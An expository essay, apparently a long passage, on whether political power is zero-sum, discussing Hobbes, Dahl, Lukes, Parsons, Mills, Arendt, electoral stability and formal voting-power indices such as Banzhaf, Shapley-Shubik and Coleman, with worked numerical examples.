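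Field illustrates the comparative idea with two people racing to grab an apple. The slower runner's speed is useless, even if it would win another race. But she also shows that Hobbes mostly used "power" to mean the strength itself. He defined glory, for instance, as the feeling that one's own power exceeds a rival's, which would be an odd definition if power already meant the excess. He also described evenly matched people as having equal power, but under the comparative definition they would have none. Friendship doesn't fit that definition either, because friends' powers add up instead of cancelling.

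On this reading, Hobbes was describing what happens when powers collide, but that does not explain why he expected them to collide so often. In a 1991 article, Read examines the three causes of quarrel that Hobbes names in *Leviathan*: gain, safety and glory. Only glory requires someone else's defeat. People can often become richer without impoverishing anyone, and peace makes both sides safer. But in the state of nature no government enforces agreements, so nobody can trust anyone, and everyone acts as if another's gain were their own loss. As a result, nearly everyone ends up less able to get what they want. A constant-sum quantity could not shrink in this way, so Hobbes's bleakest case is evidence that power in the sense of ability has no fixed total.

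### Power as control, from Dahl to Lukes

Most political scientists start from "power over" others. Max Weber defined power as people's chance of realising their will in a social action "even against the resistance" of others who take part (quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying power*). The word "even" means that power can involve resistance but does not require it. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

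Neither definition requires B to lose anything. A doctor who talks a patient out of smoking has power over the patient in Dahl's sense, and the patient may live longer because of it. B's power over A doesn't have to fall either, since two people can each change what the other does.

Read argues that a zero-sum view of power arose from how researchers measured it. To apply Dahl's definition, a researcher has to know what B would otherwise have done. Dahl and others who studied power in American communities generally assumed that B would have followed B's own preferences or interests. They could then detect A's power when A got B to act against those preferences. Open conflicts provided the clearest cases, and the political scientist Nelson Polsby compared them to an experimental test of who can affect outcomes.

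Suppose two factions in a town vote on 20 projects in a year. They agree on 12 and disagree on 8, of which the first faction wins 5 and the second wins 3. A researcher who measures power only by counting wins in these disputes gives them a combined score of 8, and either faction can raise its score only by lowering the other's. If the town then hires better engineers, so that all 12 agreed projects succeed instead of 6, both factions can bring about more of what they want, but the score is still 5 to 3.

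Counting victories can show which faction is stronger, but it can't provide evidence that power is zero-sum, because the counting rule guarantees that result. William Riker modelled politics as a zero-sum game in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He granted that opponents also share advantages, but set these aside to study how to win. Read worries that theorists who do this come to treat the shared part of politics as background that needs no effort, when rivals in fact have to maintain the rules they compete under.

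Critics of the research on communities considered more kinds of conflict but still tied power to it. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people also exercise power by keeping a threatening issue off the agenda, which researchers miss if they only count decisions. They reserved "power" for cases in which interests or values clash and one side threatens severe sanctions, and called other effects on people's conduct "influence". Read objects that this definition splits mixed relationships and counts only the hostile part as power.

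In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that the powerful may shape what other people want, so that no conflict ever appears. He defined A's exercise of power over B as affecting B "in a manner contrary to B's interests". Read thinks this view in practice required a zero-sum understanding of power.

Lukes's definition does not strictly make power zero-sum, because it guarantees that B is harmed but not that B loses power. Two factories that pollute each other's water supply from opposite banks of a lake exercise power over each other in this sense. If both build more chimneys and drains, both gain more of this power and both are worse off. Gains in power can therefore be mutual even under the most negative definition in the debate.

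In the 2005 edition, Lukes redefined power as an ability to bring about significant effects, including good or bad effects on other people's interests. He now called the harmful kind "domination". Read suggests that Lukes made the change to avoid a conclusion he did not want. People who want to overthrow an oppressor need power over the oppressor and, to some extent, over one another. If all power harms those under it, they can hope only to replace one dominator with another.

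### The blame fallacy

The political scientist Keith Dowding calls a related mistake the "blame fallacy", which is to infer that if one group is powerless to bring something about, some other group must be powerful enough to stop it. Read quotes his objection that "powerless groups can be powerless all on their own".

The usual reason is a collective action problem, in which people would all gain from acting together but each does better by leaving the work to others. Suppose clean air is worth 100 to each of a town's 1,000 residents, and a campaign for it would cost 50,000. If everyone contributed 50, each would be 50 better off. But one person's contribution hardly affects whether the campaign succeeds, so each resident prefers to save the money, and the campaign never starts. The local steelworks goes on polluting without having done anything to prevent the campaign. Dowding calls this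 luck, and systematic luck where the structure of a society makes it predictable. In a later reply to critics, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, he again connects powerlessness with collective action problems.

Lukes (2012), in *Power and luck*, objects to this way of separating power from luck, and suggests that focusing on strategic actors excludes questions about power that a wider view would raise. In the steelworks example, if residents keep quiet because they expect the company to close the plant if they speak up, the company's ability to leave affects them much as a spoken threat would, and "luck" seems the wrong word. One test is whether the residents could have organised if the company had not minded. If not, their powerlessness comes from their own coordination problem.

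How a group became powerless is a separate question from who would lose if it gained power, so the fallacy doesn't settle whether the residents can gain power without anyone else losing it. Nobody took the residents' power from them, but if they organise now, the steelworks loses its freedom to pollute. If they had instead failed to coordinate on a flood wall that everyone wanted, they could have solved that problem without anyone losing anything.

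### Hard cases

A vaccine that stops an epidemic lets everyone work, travel and meet again. This increases everyone's power as *Leviathan* defines it, but not as *The Elements of Law* does, because nobody's advantage over anyone else has changed. Whoever decides who gets the first doses gains power over the rest by controlling a scarce supply. That power disappears once doses are plentiful and anyone may make them, but everyone keeps the added ability. Someone who holds that power is zero-sum could reply that immunity is health, not power, but this defends the premise only if "power" is limited to power over others.

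Power over someone can increase what that person is able to do. When a teacher makes a pupil practise arithmetic that the pupil would rather skip, the pupil becomes able to do more. This is power in Dahl's sense. Lukes's 1974 definition excludes it because the lessons serve the pupil's interests, and Bachrach and Baratz would call it influence unless the teacher made serious threats. The teacher loses something as the lessons succeed, since a pupil who can check the answers no longer has to take the teacher's word for them, but the teacher can still do everything he or she could do before.

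The relation between master and servant fits the premise much better, which is why Pagano uses it as a model of a positional good. If the master directs 10 of the servant's 16 waking hours, the servant directs 6, and the master can direct an eleventh only by leaving the servant 5. Their aims need not conflict. Read gives the example of two people who both want leisure and could both have it, until one of them gets it by enslaving the other.

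Treating a servant well doesn't give back the hours that the master controls. As Read remarks, benefits that come entirely from someone else's act, as when a slaveholder feeds his slaves well, don't show that the recipients have much power. A wage is different if the servant can spend it freely and leave, because it gives the servant means that the master does not control. A paid servant may therefore have less say over the working day and still be able to do more overall.

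Hobbes thought of all command as one person's will causing another person's act. Read shows that this makes power zero-sum for a purely formal reason, since only one of the two can be the cause. It also led Hobbes to hold that whoever can limit a king is the king's superior, which overlooks the possibility that a king and an assembly can each restrain the other. Read points out that subordinates in real organisations have to use their own judgement and have many ways of pushing back.

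Trade can give two countries more power over each other. David Baldwin, a scholar of international relations, argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that A's ability to get B to do something can grow at the same time as B's ability to get A to do it. Suppose stopping trade would at first cost each of two countries 1 billion a year, but 20 billion once their industries rely on each other. Each could then demand far larger concessions by threatening to stop trading, provided the other believed the threat. It might not, because carrying out the threat would also cost the country making it 20 billion. Subtracting one country's power over the other from the reverse gives zero both before and after, which hides that each has gained influence over the other's decisions and lost some control over its own.

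"Relative power" is ambiguous because it can mean a state's share of the total or its lead over a rival. Suppose rival states with 100,000 and 60,000 soldiers both double their forces. The stronger state still has 62.5% of their combined soldiers, so neither has gained in share. But its lead has grown from 40,000 to 80,000, so by Hobbes's measure it has gained and the weaker state has lost. A neighbour with 110,000 soldiers, which used to outnumber each of them, now faces two larger armies and has lost on both measures. Read finds a similar pattern in Machiavelli, for whom the Senate and people of Rome could gain power together, but only by conquering someone else. If the rivals instead use their soldiers to build flood defences, both can do twice as much and nobody loses.

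The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz held that the two sides' interests in a war exactly cancel. Read answers that this would make political power zero-sum only if a party's power in peacetime depended on its chances in a future fight. Baldwin rejects that assumption for states. He thinks a statement about power means little unless it specifies who has power over whom and to do what, because an army that decides one dispute may be worse than useless in another.

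### Which meanings support the premise

| What "power" means | Must someone else lose power when A gains it? |
|---|---|
| Ability to bring about outcomes (*Leviathan*, Morriss) | No |
| Ability to change what others do (Dahl) | No, since both can gain a hold on each other |
| Harming others' interests (Lukes in 1974) | No, although someone suffers harm |
| Excess over a rival (*The Elements of Law*) | Yes, if power can be negative |
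| Share of influence, or of victories in disputes | Yes |
| Final say over a given decision | Yes |

If power means ability, the vaccine example shows that it is not always zero-sum. If power means control over others, the trading partners example shows that no general rule holds, and whether a particular gain reduces someone else's power is a question of fact. The answer depends largely on whether the other side can respond in kind, refuse or leave.

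The last three meanings make the premise true but less informative. Shares of wealth are constant-sum too, so comparing total wealth with shares of power changes the measure as well as the subject. A smaller share is also not always an injustice. When a country doubled its electorate by giving women the vote, each man's share of the vote fell by half, and few people now think this wronged men.

An argument that uses the premise that power is zero-sum has to use "power" in the same sense throughout. The claim that losing power harms people even if their consumption rises is most plausible when power means an ability, such as being able to quit a job or refuse an order. The claim that one party's gain is another's loss is most secure when power means a share of the total. People can lose some of their share without losing any ability, so both claims can be true in their own senses without together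 showing that one party's gain harms others. The sense of power that comes closest to supporting both claims is the final say over a given decision. If one party alone decides whether a payment continues, the people who live on it don't decide, and they depend on what that party chooses.

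## Whether the total power in a society can grow

Two farmers can both become more able to do what they want, and two trading partners can both gain power over each other. It is harder to say whether the total power in a society can grow, because any control a government gains might seem to be control that its citizens lose. American sociologists took up this question in the 1950s, in a dispute about who ran the United States.

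### Mills on the power elite

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small group of corporate executives, senior politicians and generals made the most important decisions in the United States. An economy of many small firms had given way to two or three hundred giant corporations. Meanwhile, a loose set of states had acquired a strong federal executive, and a once small military had become the most expensive part of government. Mills defined the powerful as "those who are able to realize their will, even if others resist it", and thought this ability came from their posts. He wrote that the hundred most powerful Americans would be powerless without their positions in large institutions.

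Mills accepted that others had some influence. In a 1957 lecture, *The Structure of Power in American Society*, he placed trade unions, farm organisations and most of Congress at a middle level, where groups bargained over their slice of the existing pie. The top level dealt with war, peace and economic slumps. His example was the 1955 crisis over Formosa, now Taiwan, when Congress gave up debating decisions that bordered on war.

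Critics attacked Mills's book from all sides, as Summers recounts in *C. Wright Mills's The Power Elite*. The reviewer Adolf Berle found "an uncomfortable degree of truth" in it but called it "an angry cartoon".

Talcott Parsons, a sociologist at Harvard, raised a more basic objection in a review article, *The Distribution of Power in American Society* (1957). He disputed some of Mills's facts, but also Mills's concept of power. Parsons thought this concept was "zero-sum", meaning that one group has power only by preventing another from getting what it wants. Read thinks Parsons probably introduced the terms "zero-sum", "power to" and "power over" to the study of power.

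Parsons granted that people compete over power, as they do over wealth. He also thought that power, like wealth, "has to be divided or allocated, but it also has to be produced". He defined power as the capacity to mobilise a society's resources for goals to which the public is, or may become, committed.

The charge against Mills is only partly fair. Mills wrote that the means of power "have increased enormously", and in the lecture he described modern history as both the enlargement and the centralisation of those means. He said that Caesar could do less with Rome than Napoleon with France, and Napoleon less than Lenin with Russia. He could not have written this if he believed the total was fixed. His complaint was about who commanded the larger total, and showing that the total can grow does not answer it. As Read points out, Parsons could be right about the nature of power even if a small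 group was gaining it at everyone else's expense.

### Power as credit

Parsons developed the comparison with money in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), which Read reconstructs. A banknote is useless in itself, and people accept it because they expect others to accept it too. An official's order likewise works mostly because people regard it as binding, so the official does not have to persuade or threaten each of them. Just as money can buy many things, the authority to make binding decisions can serve many goals.

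Banks can increase the amount of money without taking any from their depositors. Suppose people deposit 100 in a bank, which keeps 10 and lends 90 to a firm. The depositors still have 100 to spend and the firm now has 90, so the total has grown from 100 to 190. If the firm builds a workshop and repays the loan, the economy has also gained a workshop. This works only as long as the depositors do not all want their money back at once.

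In politics, trust in office-holders takes the place of deposits. Citizens agree to obey laws and support policies they have not individually approved, and expect the government to use this freedom for goals they share. The government can then begin a dam that takes ten years to build, which it could hardly do if it needed everyone's consent again each month. Coercion backs both systems, since courts make borrowers repay and police enforce the law, and Parsons considered it necessary but secondary.

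| Economy | Political system |
|---|---|
| Money | Power to make binding decisions |
| Deposits in a bank | Trust in office-holders |
| Loans for new investment | New policies and commitments |
| Courts that enforce repayment | Police and courts that enforce the law |
| No net investment | Routine government without new initiatives |
| Expansion of credit | Creation of new power |
| Run on a bank | Sudden collapse of trust |

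On this account, zero-sum power is a special case. If an economy has no net new investment, one person can become richer only if another becomes poorer, although everyone still benefits from the workshops earlier generations built. Likewise, if officials only carry out routine functions, one person can gain power only if another loses it. The total amount of power grows when the public feels that something ought to be done and accepts new obligations that let leaders act in new ways. Parsons's main example was the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's expansion of the government's economic role in the 1930s.

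Total power can also collapse. If the depositors in the example all demand their 100, the bank has only 10 to give them and fails, even if it is well run. Parsons thought McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations of Communist disloyalty in the early 1950s, had a similar effect on politics. In his view, the accusers gained influence but destroyed trust that every office-holder relied on, so total power shrank.

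The analogy usefully covers joint gains, joint losses and transfers in one scheme. It also offers a reason why a government can achieve far more in one decade than in another with much the same laws and police. But Parsons gave no way to measure total power, so his claims that it rose under Roosevelt and fell under McCarthy are interpretations.

Early critics doubted that power resembles money at all. Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, objected that power is a concrete capacity that rests on command of force and exists before anyone recognises it as lawful. He added that money is an instrument people use in their relations, whereas power itself creates a hierarchical relation. For example, soldiers who occupy a town can give effective orders on the first day, before anyone trusts them. Parsons could reply that such rule takes many soldiers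 and achieves little, because they must enforce every order. This seems true, but he would be conceding that power can begin without anything like a deposit.

The analogy also fails because a depositor who loses confidence in a bank can usually take the money elsewhere, while a citizen who loses confidence in a government still has to obey it. Elections allow a kind of withdrawal, but only every few years and only together with many other people.

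### Who holds the added power

The sociologist Anthony Giddens considered Parsons's theory at least as partisan as the view Parsons wanted to replace. In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), Giddens charged him with dismissing or ignoring most of what divided the two views, and with losing sight of the people leaders use their power against. Parsons relied on shared values to explain why citizens trust a government, but Giddens wanted to know how people come to share those values and what keeps them in agreement. A government that has controlled the schools and newspapers for 20 years, for example, has partly manufactured its citizens' trust.

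Lukes made a similar complaint in *Power: A Radical View*, that the conflict in power "disappears altogether from view" when theorists treat power as a mere capacity. He wanted to call cooperation without any conflict of interests "influence" instead. But a town that has learned to build flood walls can do something it could not do before, whatever we call it. Even Giddens, in a passage that Lukes quotes, accepted that leadership positions "generate" power that a group can use for aims most of its members want. So Parsons's claim that power can grow still holds if power means ability.

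Read's criticism seems the most damaging. Read argues that Parsons explains how power grows for "the system" but never how the increase reaches parties, classes, households or individuals, and compares him to an economist who can track a country's GDP but has nothing to say about median household income. In Parsons's theory, citizens mainly create power for the government and then obey it, just as they could under an oligarchy.

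Suppose a kingdom can complete 10 large public works a year, of which the court chooses 6 and the villages choose 4. Better tax collection raises the total to 30, and now the court chooses 25 and the villages choose 5. Total power in Parsons's sense has tripled, and the villages can get slightly more done, but their share of the decisions has fallen from 40% to about 17%. Parsons would be right that power had grown, and Mills that it had become concentrated. If the villages had chosen only 3 works, the total would still have tripled, so Parsons's theory does not distinguish an outcome in which the villages gain power from one in which they lose it.

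The historical sociologist Michael Mann kept Parsons's idea that power can grow but asked who benefits. He distinguished distributive power, which A has over B, from collective power, which A and B have together. The dictionary entry *collective and distributive power* traces this distinction to Parsons. Distributive power is zero-sum, whereas people gain collective power when they cooperate to increase their joint power over nature or over a third party. Collective power can therefore grow at the expense of outsiders. Two villages might drain a swamp together without taking anything from anyone, but they might also join forces to conquer a third.

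Mann applied the idea to the first states, which arose around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere. According to Read, Mann thought their creation enormously increased collective power, since rulers could now organise labour and armies on a new scale. But he thought most people were worse off. They were in a kind of cage because they could no longer escape "particular social and territorial relationships", and the services rulers provided were inseparable from exploitation.

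This history is speculative, and nobody can now check how farmers of the time fared, but the mechanism is plausible. A large irrigation system needs someone to coordinate it, and whoever coordinates it can cut off a disobedient farmer's water. The same organisation then increases both what the society can do and the coordinator's power over its members. How much the members lose depends heavily on whether they can leave.

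If the total power in a society can grow, power is not strictly zero-sum, but it may still be win-lose, meaning that when some people gain power, others lose some. A New Deal law of 1935 gave American workers a protected right to bargain collectively and took away employers' freedom to refuse. The law may have increased total power, but employers still lost some of theirs.

Read rejects the zero-sum view but calls an increase in power for literally everyone "an impossible outcome". He warns against judging reforms by that standard, because hardly any would pass. "Impossible" seems too strong if power means ability, as the vaccine example shows. It is closer to the truth for changes in political institutions, where somebody usually already holds the decision-making power that others are trying to get.

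### Arendt on acting in concert

Unlike Parsons, the political theorist Hannah Arendt put citizens at the center of her theory. In *The Human Condition* (1958) and *On Violence* (1970), both of which Read discusses, she described power as the human ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group, never to an individual, and it "vanishes the moment they disperse". Ten thousand people who gather in a square to demand an election have power in this sense, but they lose it when they go their separate ways home.

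On Arendt's view, power has no fixed total, because people can create it by coming together. But she treated power as either present or absent, so her account is of little help in judging whether one society contains more power than another, or whether a reform has added to it.

She also called power an end in itself, meaning that a shared public life is valuable beyond any particular law or policy it produces. Read illustrates this with voting. Someone who votes for a candidate wants that candidate to win, but also helps sustain the practice of holding elections. Individuals matter in her account in a way they do not in Parsons's, because each can contribute something distinctive to public life.

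The account has difficulty explaining violence, which Arendt called the opposite of power. She attributed the American defeat in Vietnam to the power of guerrillas who were poorly equipped but well organised, and saw it as a case of power defeating violence. Yet the guerrillas were organised largely to carry out violence. She also held that totalitarian rulers turn to terror when they have lost power, but granted that they still need secret police and informers as a "power basis".

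People can also act in concert to dominate others. The guards of a prison have power in Arendt's sense, because they coordinate and would lose control if each went home. If the prisoners organised too, both groups would have power, and each would make it harder for the other to get its way. Arendt's account therefore shows how power can arise without anyone handing it over, but it does not rule out that others lose as a result.

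### Elections as a test case

In a democratic election, rivals compete for a fixed number of seats but also cooperate to maintain the rules. William Riker's zero-sum model of politics left out this cooperation, yet in the early 1980s he said of election losers, "It is they who decide when and how and whether to fight on" (quoted by Fieschi in *Democracy's losers*, 2019). If the winners are better off when the losers accept defeat, both sides can gain from agreeing on rules, so the election as a whole is not zero-sum.

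The political theorist Mark Haugaard goes further in *Democracy, Political Power, and Authority* (2010). The defeated side in a struggle without rules may remain subordinate for good, but in a democracy it may win next time. Both sides therefore have an interest in preserving the rules, and Haugaard concludes that the total power of the system has increased.

Taking turns in office does not by itself show that total power can grow. Suppose whoever governs makes 10 important decisions per term. If two evenly matched parties alternate in office, each makes 5 per term on average. If they instead fight once and the winner rules permanently, then before the fight each can also expect to make 5 per term, so the total is 10 in both cases.

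The increase has to come from the conflict that the rules prevent and the freedoms they protect. If fighting and sabotage would stop the government from carrying out 3 of its 10 decisions, each party could expect to make only 3.5 that take effect, so peaceful elections would give both an extra 1.5. The losing party also remains free to speak, organise and stand again, which takes no decisions away from the winner. Elections can therefore be positive-sum in what the parties are able to do, even though control over the decisions is constant-sum.

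A simple model shows when a party that has just lost an election has reason to accept the result. Let $V$ be the value of one term in office, $p$ the party's chance of winning each later election, and $\delta$ the weight it gives to each term relative to the one before, a number between 0 and 1. If the party accepts defeat, it gets nothing this term and expects $pV$ in every later one, which is worth

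$$\frac{\delta\,pV}{1-\delta}.$$

Suppose it could instead rebel at a cost $c$, with a probability $q$ of taking power at once and keeping it for good. Rebellion is then worth

$$\frac{qV}{1-\delta}-c.$$

With $V=10$, $\delta=0.8$, $p=0.5$ and $q=0.3$, accepting defeat is worth 20 to the party and rebelling is worth $15-c$, so the party would accept defeat even if rebellion cost nothing.

### When the same side always loses

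If $p$ falls to zero, accepting defeat is worth nothing to the party, while rebelling is still worth $15-c$. The party then keeps the peace only if $c$ is at least 15. It may still obey the law and contest elections as before, but because it fears the consequences of rebelling, not because it hopes to govern. Peace therefore doesn't prove that a country's elections have increased everyone's power.

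Read places the same limit on Haugaard's argument. The losers need a real chance of success in later elections, as well as the formal right to vote and nominate candidates. If the same people always win, it is doubtful that democracy expands power for everyone who takes part.

Northern Ireland is a hard case for the view that voting rights are enough. The Ulster Unionist Party governed there continuously from 1921 until 1972, when the British government suspended the regional parliament amid widespread violence. Irish nationalists, most of them Catholic, could vote and win seats but had no realistic chance of forming a government. The violence had other causes too, including discrimination in housing and jobs, so it is unclear from this history how much permanent electoral defeat contributed.

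Permanent losers can still have some power. A minority may lose every vote on taxes but belong to the majority on schools, and courts may protect its members' property and freedom of worship no matter who governs. Haugaard includes equality, impartiality and a "separation of spheres" among the principles that let people play the democratic game repeatedly. If separation of spheres means that winning an election does not give the winners control of everything else, it would leave the losers room to run their own lives. But most of what the losers can do would then come from those protections rather than from the prospect of winning.

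The anarchist writer Kevin Carson believes that most Americans lose whichever party governs. His essay *Yes, Politics is a Zero-Sum Game* (2024) replies to a video by Shai Davidai, a social psychologist at Columbia Business School, who argues that "politics is a game where we all win, or lose, together". Davidai points out that most laws get support from both parties, and that the number of people who can influence the country's direction is not fixed.

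Carson answers that agreement between the parties shows only that they serve the same class. On his account, both accept the existing system of land ownership and credit, strong copyright, and large subsidies to corporations, so these matters never come up for debate. He says single-payer health insurance has broad public support but no chance in Congress. Mills similarly held that ordinary politics takes place at a middle level, well below the most important decisions.

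Carson is right that bipartisan votes are poor evidence of shared interests, since two parties can agree at the expense of people whom neither represents. Davidai's point about numbers does not settle whether total power can grow, because although a country can let any number of people take part in a decision, each additional participant reduces everyone else's share of the influence. But Carson's claim that capital prevails whenever it disagrees with the majority is too broad to rest on a single health policy.

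Carson's economic argument supports a weaker claim than the one in his title. He concedes that both sides normally gain something from a transaction, or they would not both take part. He objects that landlords, employers and patent holders can often charge as much as the other side will bear. If a flat is worth 1,000 a month to a tenant and costs the landlord 400 to provide, any rent between those figures divides a gain of 600. Dividing the gain is constant-sum, since each extra unit of rent comes from the tenant, but renting the flat still creates the 600.

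Monopoly can also reduce the total. Suppose a drug costs 10 per dose to make, and one patient would pay 100 for a dose while another would pay 50. A patent holder that has to charge both the same price earns 90 by selling one dose at 100, but only 80 by selling two at 50, so it charges 100 and the second patient goes without. If competitors could sell the drug at 10, the patients would gain 90 and 40, raising the total gain from 90 to 130, although the patent holder would lose its 90. Defenders of patents would reply that without the prospect of that 90, nobody might have developed the drug. Either way, the patent holder and the patients have opposed interests in the price, but patent law also affects the total gain to be divided between them.

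## What formal measures of power show

Parsons claimed that a society's total power can grow, but he gave no way to measure it. Mathematicians and economists have measured power in narrower settings, such as committees, contests and games, where the rules specify exactly what each party can do. Some of their measures divide up a total that is fixed at one by definition, while others count what each party can bring about and have no fixed total.

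### Three voters

In a committee that votes yes or no on proposals, a voter is pivotal if changing that vote alone would change the result. The number of votes someone holds is a poor guide to how often they are pivotal. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them have a majority, so all three are equally powerful. They would still be equally powerful if the largest member took 1 percentage point from the second, but if it took 4 points, it would hold 52% and decide everything alone.

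The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, is the probability that a voter is pivotal if everyone else votes yes or no at random. Let $v(S)=1$ if the members of a group $S$ can pass a proposal on their own, and $v(S)=0$ if they cannot. With $n$ voters, the score of voter $i$ is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

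The sum counts the groups that fail without voter $i$ and succeed with $i$.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's index of 1954 weights the same groups differently. Imagine that voters come out in support of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The voter whose support first makes the proposal pass is pivotal, and a voter's score is the fraction of all orders in which this happens:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

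where $s$ is the number of voters in $S$. Each order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the scores always sum to 1.

In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman instead measured the power of a collectivity to act, which is the fraction of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that lead to approval. This power belongs to the committee as a whole, not to any member.

Suppose three voters, A, B and C, can act only if they all agree. Only one of the eight ways they can vote passes a proposal, so the committee's power to act is 1/8. A is pivotal only if B and C both vote yes, which happens in one of four cases, so A's Banzhaf score is 1/4. A's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3, because the last voter to join is always pivotal and A is last in two of the six possible orders.

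Now suppose they switch to majority rule. Four of the eight combinations pass, so the power to act rises to 1/2. A is pivotal whenever B and C disagree, which happens in two of four cases. The second voter to join is now pivotal, and A is second in two of the six orders.

| Rule | Shapley-Shubik scores (A, B, C) | Banzhaf scores (A, B, C) | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Unanimity | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/8 |
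| Majority | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A decides alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 |

On the Shapley-Shubik index, nobody gained anything from the switch to majority rule. On the Banzhaf index, everybody's power doubled.

The sum of the Banzhaf scores, which rose from 3/4 to 3/2, is the average number of voters who could each have changed the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, warn against reading such sums as total influence, because several voters can be pivotal at the same time. When a majority wins by two votes to one, for example, either of the two winners could have reversed the result.

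Coleman's measure describes the group as a whole, but it gives a dictatorship the same score as majority rule. It shows how much the group can do but not who decides, which is the weakness Read found in Parsons's theory. *The Coleman-Shapley-Index* proposes addressing both questions with individual scores that add up to the committee's power to act. Three equal voters then get 1/24 each under unanimity and 1/6 each under majority rule, while a dictator gets the whole 1/2. This seems the most useful of the voting measures for the dispute about power, because the total can change and the scores still show how it is divided.

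### What the voters gave up

The switch to majority rule also took away each voter's veto. Coleman measured the power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it. Leech (2002) argues in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule* that later writers neglected these measures. A voter's power to prevent action is the fraction of successful votes that the voter could have blocked. The power to initiate action is the fraction of failed votes that the voter could have turned into successes.

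Under unanimity, each of the three voters has a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/7. Under majority rule, both are 1/2. Moving from unanimity to majority rule therefore takes away each voter's complete veto but gives them a better chance of getting things done. That is probably a good exchange if they are deciding where to build a bridge, but a bad one for a voter whose house the others may propose to confiscate.

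A greater power to act isn't always desirable either. In one of Coleman's examples, any farmer in a group can decide alone to pollute the stream beside their land. With three farmers, the group's power to act is 7/8, but each farmer can prevent pollution in only one of the seven cases where it would occur. Stopping the pollution would probably take a majority vote, which is harder to get.

The scores also depend on the assumption that people vote independently. Suppose B and C always vote the same way. Under unanimity, A is pivotal whenever they vote yes, which is half the time. Under majority rule, A is never pivotal, because B and C decide every vote together. Switching from unanimity to majority rule, which doubled everyone's power in the table, now removes all of A's power. For a permanent minority, like the nationalists in Northern Ireland, the switch can be win-lose even though everyone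 gains in the standard calculation.

Even a voter with no power gets the result they want about half the time in this model. Napel gives the general probability of success as $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\beta_i$. Under A's dictatorship, B and C have scores of zero but still succeed half the time because they happen to agree with A, which Dowding would call luck.

### Influence and prizes

Coleman objected that the Shapley-Shubik index treats voters as rivals bargaining over a fixed payoff. He argued that most collective decisions are about actions, such as passing a law, whose consequences the voters cannot divide among themselves. He allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention where the delegations that backed the winner share out the jobs.

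Felsenthal and Machover develop this into a distinction between power as influence over a group's decisions and power as an expected share of a prize that goes to the winners. An amount of influence is meaningful on its own, and shares can be calculated from it. Power over a prize is meaningful only as a share, so its total is constant by definition, as it is when researchers count victories in disputes.

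Whether forming a bloc looks worthwhile can depend on whether power is measured as a share of the total or as the probability of being pivotal. Critics of power indices had pointed out that if four Mediterranean countries in the 15-member Council of the European Union merged their votes into one bloc, their combined share of Banzhaf power would fall from roughly 0.32 to 0.25, and questioned why they would do so. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the bloc's probability of being pivotal would be 0.355, against a sum of 0.325 for the four countries separately, although they doubt that such a comparison is strictly meaningful. They also suggest that if the bloc has enough influence, its members have no reason to mind other countries gaining some too.

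One answer is that members would mind if the other countries wanted to use influence against them. The Banzhaf index can't measure this because it doesn't account for countries' preferences.

A change of rules can also reduce everyone's influence. When the United States and Britain designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the 1940s, the Americans wanted major decisions to require four fifths of the votes, which would give them a veto because they held 33%. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them.

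Leech's calculations for the IMF's board of governors support Keynes. As the required majority rises, the Banzhaf scores of the five largest members all fall, including that of the United States. At the 85% needed for special decisions, every measure of their power is close to zero except the American power to prevent action, which is complete. The Americans may still have chosen sensibly, because they didn't trust the new institution, and a country that mainly fears what others will do has good reason to trade influence for a veto.

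### Contests that use up the prize

Voting rules settle disputes using few resources. When parties instead have to spend resources to win, competing for a fixed prize can reduce their combined wealth.

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Two rivals compete for a prize worth $V$ to each of them, such as control of an office. They spend $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each one's chance of winning is its spending divided by the total. The first rival therefore expects to gain

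$$\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}\,V-x_1.$$

It should spend more until one extra unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected prize, which means

$$\frac{x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2}\,V=1.$$

The other rival faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount, $x$, and the condition becomes $V/(4x)=1$. Each spends a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half of it.

If two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 25 and has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects a net gain of 25. If they tossed a coin for it instead, each would expect 50. Their chances of winning add up to 100% however much they spend, but spending more leaves them with less wealth in total.

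The two sides could agree to spend only 5 each, which would leave their chances unchanged and save 40 in total. But if one keeps to the agreement, the other does best by spending about 17, which raises its chance of winning to 78% and its expected gain from 45 to about 60. The agreement therefore needs enforcement, as in an arms race between states.

Waste grows with the number of rivals. With $n$ equal rivals, total spending is $V(n-1)/n$, so ten rivals together spend 90% of the prize's value. Waste also depends on how strongly spending affects the result. If each rival's chance is proportional to its spending raised to a power $r$, two equal rivals each spend $rV/4$, for $r$ up to 2. Together they spend the prize's full value at $r=2$ but only a tenth of it at $r=0.2$. A rule that makes money less decisive, such as free airtime for all candidates, can therefore leave both sides better off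 without changing who is likely to win.

Growth does not remove this waste. If the prize grows to 400, each of two rivals spends 100, so the contest still uses up half the prize. But each rival's expected net gain rises from 25 to 100, so the waste need not cancel the gains from growth.

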